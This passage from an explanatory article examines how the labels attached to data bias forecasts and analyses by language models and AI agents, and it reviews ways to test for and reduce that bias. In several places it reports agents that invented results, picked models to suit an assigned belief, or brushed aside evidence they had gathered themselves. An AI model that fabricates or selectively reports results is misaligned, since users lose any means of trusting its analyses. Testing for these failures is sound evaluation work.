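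In the logs, the personas' average results were nearly identical in the first round. The gap widened as each agent decided what to try next, and widened again when the agents chose which model to report. In one pair, both agents got almost the same small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent treated them as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and added controls.

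Reading the final reports would not have exposed this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 analyses. In a sample of 40 analyses, most of the human reviewers passed 78%.

Assigned beliefs had less influence in other experiments. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed the share of supportive verdicts only modestly. Telling them to look for support had a much larger effect. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), an assigned belief changed the agents' methods but not their estimates or verdicts. An instruction to look for supportive findings raised one agent's share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90% but hardly changed its estimates.

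The personas used by Miao and colleagues may have had more influence because the prompt reminded the agents of them at the start of every round, with the words "Recall your perspective on this research question". The agents also had to fit 100 varied models, which gave them many to choose from. The experiment shows how a belief can shape an analysis, but the agents may have been playing a role, so it doesn't show that an ordinary agent's own beliefs do the same.

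Yang's agents had no persona, which makes the experiment more relevant to ordinary use. But changing "alcohol" to "vaccination" may change more than the belief, because developers may have trained a model to be careful with claims that vaccines are harmful. That caution could produce the same results. Miao and colleagues avoid this problem because they never change the label. The problem would be smaller in a trend test with electric and diesel cars than in one with vaccines.

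### What to log and what to check

For a trend forecast, the log should contain the exact prompt, every model the agent fitted, in order, the forecast from each, the months and points it left out, and the reason for each change. It should also record the final estimate and the verdict separately, with the rule that connects them. Otherwise, a tester could miss an effect like the one Alizadeh and colleagues found, where the verdicts changed but the estimates did not.

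The first check is whether the reported number came from the agent's code. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents invented their results or recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. Their AI auditor therefore read the full transcript of every run, including the code and its output.

Next, the tester can compare the label's effect at each stage. If the first forecasts under "diesel car sales" and "type A events" are about the same but the later ones differ, the belief is affecting the search. If the full sets of forecasts are similar and only the reported ones differ, it is affecting the selection. The tester can also compare when the agent stops, since it might stop after one model when the forecast is low and try six more when it is high.

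Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the results of analyses that an agent could have chosen. It is twice the share of results at least as extreme in the same direction. Suppose runs under different labels produce 400 acceptable forecasts, and 12 of them are 124 or lower. A reported forecast of 124 then has an m-value of 2 × 12/400 = 0.06. A low m-value is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the analysis is wrong, because the correct analysis will be unusual if most agents make the same mistake.

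The tester should also check whether the agent used the evidence it found. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports that in 91% of sessions, agents looking for the cause of a fault came across evidence that could distinguish between the possible causes, but only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were right. One agent ran three experiments that all counted against a diagnosis, then settled on that diagnosis 14 experiments later.

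An agent can record an objection in its log without taking it seriously. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that declared a hypothesis refuted because no model scored above 85% on data the agent had generated itself. The agent noted that these data might be harder than real data, then dismissed the idea with arguments that didn't address it, even though an earlier, easier version of the data had produced a score of 100%. Similarly, an agent forecasting a trend might write "the recent rise may be genuine" but still drop the last three months and never report the forecast with them included.

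## Reducing the effect without losing useful knowledge

Suppose a tester finds that the words "diesel car sales" lower a model's forecasts by more than its beliefs about those sales justify. The tester can change the prompt, have a numeric method make the forecast and limit how much the language model may change it, or retrain the model. Any of these can also remove useful knowledge, because a true label often improves a forecast.

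Researchers have tested whether removing names, adding data or clarifying the task reduces the effect of names and labels on predictions. They have tested the other remedies only on related errors, such as overreaction, so predicting how well those would work against a cover story takes some guesswork.

### Removing the name

Replacing "diesel car sales" with "type A events" takes a few seconds and removes the story effect completely, because the model then produces the neutral forecast. It also prevents the model from using anything it learned about diesel cars in training. Ma and colleagues found that names helped little once the models had 100 examples, so replacing them suits long series better than short ones.

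The user can hide what the numbers measure and still give the model useful facts about them, such as an upper limit. For example, the user can replace the column header "percent of households with a landline" with "type A values, which cannot exceed 100".

Removing the name fails if the model infers the subject anyway. Ma and colleagues took the reasoning that two models wrote before predicting, deleted every word that also appeared in the prompt, and used a classifier to predict which of nine scientific fields the remaining text came from. When the prompt named all the variables, the classifier typically gave the correct field a probability of 0.84 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.89 for Qwen3.5-397B. When the prompt named none, the probabilities were 0.39 and 0.42, compared with 0.11 by chance. The models may have partly recognised the field from the values, or the classifier may have picked up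 something else about each dataset, such as the number of columns.

### Adding data

A longer series should weaken the prior, as contradicting examples did in Ma and colleagues' formula tasks. A user who already has more history can include it immediately. Otherwise, going from 8 monthly counts to 24 means waiting 16 months.

Splitting the same eight months into 35 weekly counts adds almost no information about the slope if the noise in each week is independent, because each weekly count is noisier relative to its size. A model might still treat the longer list as stronger evidence and rely less on the label, but then one error would only be offsetting another. If the weight a model gives to its prior doesn't change as the history gets longer, adding data hasn't reduced the label's effect.

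The user can also add a solved problem of the same kind to the prompt, with an earlier series, its text and the values that followed. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the *Context is Key* tasks, where it reduced the error of 14 out of 16 models. GPT-4o improved by 48%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve, and Qwen-2.5-14B got 9% worse. But the text in that benchmark is always relevant, so the solved problems showed the models how to use it. To make a model rely less on a label, the user would probably need an example with a misleading label, which the paper did not test.

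### Telling the model what to do

There is little reason to expect that instructing a model to use only the numbers and ignore what they measure would help much. Telling models to treat the names as meaningful hardly changed Ma and colleagues' results, and the models in Eliseev and Seleznev's fake-date tests drew on later knowledge even though the prompt forbade it. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found that a warning about extrapolation bias reduced overreaction in Qwen3-32B but did not remove it.

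None of these experiments tested an instruction to ignore the cover story. A tester could add one to every prompt and measure the story effect again. If the forecasts for "diesel car sales" and "type A events" still differ by more than sampling noise, the instruction has not removed the effect, even if the model's output includes a claim that it ignored the label.

A more specific instruction leaves the model less to decide. "Fit a least-squares line to all eight months and report its value at month 12" has one right answer, 136, and a model that can run code should nearly always find it. The best evidence that a clearer description reduces a label's effect is Yang's medical task, where it removed less than half of that effect on GLM-5.2's verdicts.

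Specifying the method takes no extra computation, but the user has to know which method is right. If diesel sales are about to level off, a model that follows the specified method will still report 136.

### Forecasting first and adjusting afterwards

A user who has specified the whole calculation no longer needs a language model to do it. Two-stage forecasting therefore starts with a numeric method, which forecasts from the numbers alone. The language model then reads the label and the forecast, and may change the forecast within limits if it states a reason.

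For the diesel series, the first stage gives 136. The language model might then change its answer to 128, citing falling diesel sales in most countries. The label can't have affected the first number, so the difference of −8 is the entire story effect. A user who already expects diesel sales to fall can start from 136 to avoid counting that belief twice.

The limit is hard to choose. A prior like the one in the side-effects example justifies a shift of −8.3, so a limit of 10 points would allow that shift and block a drop to 106. It would also block a correct forecast of zero for a dealer about to close. One solution is to limit only adjustments based on general expectations and exempt those based on known events or hard ceilings. The model's stated reason shows which kind of adjustment it is making.

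A model's explanation can help identify a bad adjustment, but a correct explanation doesn't guarantee a good one. Ashok and colleagues asked models to explain how the text should affect the forecast before forecasting. Three language models then compared each explanation with a reference explanation that human reviewers had checked. In 75% of the tasks, the best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, explained the effect correctly and the text cut their error by at least half in the period it was about. In other tasks, models explained the effect correctly without improving the forecast that much, which Ashok and colleagues call the "Execution Gap". No incorrect explanation came with an improved forecast. A program can also reject any adjustment that goes in the opposite direction to its stated reason.

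Ashok and colleagues also tested the two-stage approach. A numeric model drew a set of forecasts, and the language model corrected either their median or each forecast separately. They tried both methods with three numeric models, giving six versions. For 13 of 17 language models, the best of the six beat prompting the model directly. That comparison favours correction because it picks the best of six versions for each language model. The most successful single version, which corrected each forecast from Lag-Llama, a time-series foundation model, beat direct prompting for 11 of the 17.

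The gain varied a lot between models. On a scale where lower is better, GPT-5.2's best score went from 0.271 to 0.167 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.114 to 0.110, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did best without a first stage. The design doesn't limit the size of a correction, and the benchmark contains no false text, so we don't know how well it would work with an opposed story.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as Forecasting Planner*, were stricter. In their system, LAFP, the language model chooses between forecasts but never writes one. The program divides the forecast period into stretches and searches through possible futures, much as a chess program searches through moves:

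1. The numeric model generates eight continuations for the next stretch.
2. The language model decides whether the text is relevant to that stretch. If it is, the model ranks the eight. If not, the program picks one at random.
3. The numeric model extends the chosen continuation to the end of the period.
4. The language model scores the complete forecast from 0 to 9 for consistency with the text.
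5. The program credits that score to every choice that led to the forecast, and starts again, for 64 rounds.

When the text is relevant, the program picks the continuation with the highest value of

average score + c × p × √N / (1 + n).

Here p is larger for continuations that the model ranked higher, n is the number of times the program has tried this continuation, N is the total number of tries for all eight, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as the program tries a continuation more times, so the scores gradually outweigh the initial ranking.

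Nguyen and colleagues tested LAFP, which combines a language model with a numeric model, using four small language models and two numeric models on two benchmarks. LAFP matched or beat the numeric model alone in all 16 comparisons. On *Context is Key*, it cut the error by up to about 6%. The largest gain, about 60%, was for Chronos on Time-MMD, a collection of real series with written reports. Much of that gain may not come from the text, because the Chronos-only forecast was a single random draw, whereas LAFP generated 64 forecasts and favoured those near the middle. The median of 64 ordinary Chronos draws would have been a fairer comparison.

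The researchers also mixed sentences from other tasks into the text. This made direct prompting about 20% worse and prompting with step-by-step reasoning about 29% worse, but LAFP only 2% worse. Of the tests run on these systems, this one is the closest to a test with a misleading story, though the prompt still contained the correct text.

A language model that only chooses between numeric forecasts can still bias the result when the series is short. In the diesel example, the numeric forecast has an SD of 6.3, so about 95% of the sampled futures should lie between 124 and 148. Choosing the lowest of these could lower the forecast by 12 points.

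LAFP also fails when the numeric model never generates the right future. If no sampled series falls to zero at night, LAFP can't forecast that drop, even when the series is labeled "solar power". This may be why one of the small models, reasoning step by step without any numeric model, beat every version of LAFP on *Context is Key*. LAFP also needs more than 100 calls to the language model and one to two minutes per forecast, compared with about half a second for a direct prompt.

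The system in *TSFM Meets LLM*, called CoCo, gives the numeric model the final decision. The language model reads the text and makes several forecasts. Chronos-2, a newer version of Chronos, then receives the original series, the median of those forecasts and a measure of how much they varied. The researchers first trained the language model with the reward

1 / (1 + error with its advice / error without it),

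which is 0.5 if the advice makes no difference and approaches 1 as the advice removes the error. They then trained Chronos-2 to use the advice. CoCo's mean absolute error across 95 test settings was 0.719, compared with 0.738 for a Chronos-2 that had further training but no text, and 0.836 for GPT-4o.

Chronos-2 learns to give the advice more weight when the language model's forecasts agree with one another. This protects poorly against a strong prior. A language model with a strong prior that diesel sales are falling might answer 119, 120 and 121, and Chronos-2 would give the advice more weight because the answers are close. When the text was unhelpful, CoCo did worse than the numeric model alone, and confident advice was harmful. The training data may have encouraged this, because a language model wrote most of the text after seeing the future values, so the text usually pointed toward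 the correct forecast.

The evaluations of these three systems did not use different labels on the same numbers. A tester could do that by running each system on the diesel series with each of the six cover stories.

### Retraining the model

Anyone with access to a model's weights can try to change how it uses labels. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Google's Flan-PaLM models on classification tasks. They left out the instructions and replaced the usual labels with arbitrary symbols such as "Foo" and "Bar", so the models had to rely on the examples.

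The researchers then tested the models with flipped labels, which the training had not included. Accuracy in following these labels rose by 26.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 34.0 points for the 540-billion-parameter model, but average accuracy reached only about chance. The models no longer kept to the labels' usual meaning, but they didn't reliably follow the reversed one.

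On ordinary tasks with instructions and meaningful labels, the larger models became slightly more accurate, but the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 57.6%. It seems to have learned to ignore labels even when they helped. A thousand training steps took 16 minutes on 64 of Google's chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 for the largest.

Symbol tuning also improved performance on puzzles about lists of integers, so it could plausibly help with numeric series, but Wei and colleagues did not test forecasts. The equivalent for trends would be to train models on series with randomly assigned labels, so that a series labeled "diesel car sales" is as likely to rise as to fall.

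Gao and colleagues trained a model to forecast numbers better, in order to correct overreaction. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as before, and training changes only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, B could be 4,096 by 16 and A 16 by 4,096. Together they have 131,072 numbers to train, 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. The whole procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

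The training data were about 30,000 forecasting problems from AR(1) series, each with the best possible forecast as its answer. To measure overreaction, the researchers fitted

forecast error = a + b × forecast revision,

where the error is the outcome minus the forecast, and the revision is how far the model changed its forecast after seeing one more value. If b is −0.456, a model that raises its forecast by 10 points tends to end up about 4.6 points too high. The table shows b for Qwen3-32B.

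| Persistence | Original | With a warning in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.456 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1.0 | −0.260 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

None of the fine-tuned values of b differs detectably from 0, but b can be near 0 even when some forecasts are poor. When persistence is 0, the right forecast is 0 at every horizon. The fine-tuned model's forecasts for the next value were close to this, averaging 0.2 with an SD of 4, but its forecasts two steps ahead averaged 6.0 with an SD of 12.1. A tester who wants a forecast four months ahead should therefore check that horizon directly.

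Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on real monthly stock returns. Before fine-tuning, an extra percentage point in the latest return raised the model's forecast by 0.39 points. Afterwards, it lowered the forecast by 0.12 points, compared with a decrease of about 0.05 points in the actual returns. The new forecasts more accurately predicted which returns would be higher, but they averaged 2.9% a month, whereas the original model's forecasts had matched the actual average of 1.1%.

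These prompts contained only numbers, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning changes a story effect. Fine-tuning might improve the forecasts for "type A events" without changing the gap between them and the diesel forecasts. Training against story effects would require labelled series, and the developer would have to choose a standard before labelling them. The right answer for the diesel series is 136 under the instruction standard, but 127.7 under the coherence standard if the model has the prior from the side-effects example.

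### Changing the calculation as the model answers

Two other methods leave the weights alone and change the model's calculations while it is answering. In *Mitigating the Problem of Strong Priors in LMs with Context Extrapolation*, Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024) run the model twice, once with the full prompt and once with a weakened prompt that leaves it more dependent on its prior. They then combine the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities:

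new logit = full + α × (full − weakened).

In their example, GPT-2 must write the alphabet without H. After G, the logits with the full prompt are −74.8 for H and −77.8 for I, so the model wrongly ranks H above I. Without the instruction, the logits are −68.1 for H and −73.8 for I. With α = 4, they become −74.8 + 4 × (−6.7) = −101.6 for H and −77.8 + 4 × (−4.0) = −93.8 for I, so the model correctly ranks I above H.

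With α = 2, the method improved on the ordinary prompt in 41 of 44 combinations of model and task. In every task, a familiar pattern was likely to mislead the model, so Douglas and colleagues could not tell whether the method harms answers when the prior is right.

To use this against a cover story, the weakened prompt could keep the label but leave out the series. Suppose the logits for three possible forecasts are as follows (these figures are invented):

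| Forecast | Full prompt | Label only | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 136 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 150 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

With α = 1, the preferred forecast moves from 128 to 136, as intended. With α = 4, it becomes 150, which was the least likely of the three forecasts under both prompts. The method roughly doubles the computation and requires access to the logits, which aren't fully available for many commercial models.

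Feature steering changes the model's internal activity instead. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They looked for features that were more active when the model reasoned from a stated past date, and others that were more active when it relied on later knowledge. They then set individual features to chosen strengths as the model answered.

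Strengthening features of the first kind helped. The researchers asked a model to play an expert in January 2021 and say which firms Microsoft would want to buy. It named Activision, the eventual target, in seven of eight answers without steering and three of eight with steering. Suppressing the features linked to later knowledge had no useful effect. The researchers kept only settings that preserved at least 90% of the model's scores on two general tests. At stronger settings the text sometimes broke down, with Chinese characters inside English words, and the test scores did not reflect this.

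Steering did not reliably change the answers to the prediction-market questions that Merchant and Levy had used to find the features. This is discouraging for trend forecasts, which also require one narrow answer. To use steering on story effects, researchers would first have to find a feature for relying on a label. Some features also seemed to reduce the use of later knowledge only by making the model unreliable about the date. Similarly, a story effect could shrink because the model could no longer identify what the numbers were.

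### An acceptance test with two sides

A remedy is worth adopting if it reduces the story's effect on forecasts when the story is irrelevant, without making forecasts less accurate when the story is relevant. Before collecting any forecasts, the tester should decide how much story effect and how much loss of accuracy to accept. The test should include only series and labels that were not used to develop the remedy.

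For the first side, the tester can apply the instruction standard to the 300 generated series by asking the model only to continue the straight-line trend. A reasonable requirement is that the 95% interval for the average shift towards the prior lies entirely between −2 and 2 points.

The second side needs real series with true labels, an ordinary request for a forecast, and outcomes from after the model's release. Some of the labels should imply a ceiling or a coming change, because labels matter most to the forecast in those cases. The tester divides each error by that of a simple method, as before, and might allow the average ratio to rise by no more than 0.05. The whole interval for the increase has to lie below that limit, because a small test can show no significant difference even when there is a real loss. If the changes in the ratio have an SD of 0.5 across series, the formula for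 the number of series gives (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 784.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on series with random labels and runs both parts of the test. The figures in this example are invented.

| Measure | Limit | Before | After | Change (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the prior, 300 generated series | Within 2 points of 0 after training | 9.0 | 0.6 (−0.3 to 1.5) | −8.4 (−9.4 to −7.4) | Pass |
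| Relative error, 800 real series with true labels | Rise of at most 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.93 | +0.13 (0.09 to 0.17) | Fail |

The error on the real series rose mainly because of the 200 whose labels implied a ceiling or a coming change. Their error rose from 0.74 to 1.23, while the error on the other 600 rose only from 0.82 to 0.83. One of the 200 gave the percentage of households with internet access in four successive years as 88, 91, 94 and 96. When asked for the value four years later, the original model answered 99, while the fine-tuned model extended the straight line and answered 107.

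The developer could now train on a mixture of examples, using random labels for prompts to continue the numbers, and true labels with real outcomes for prompts for a forecast. The developer would then need to test the new version on new series, because the first set was used to decide what to change.
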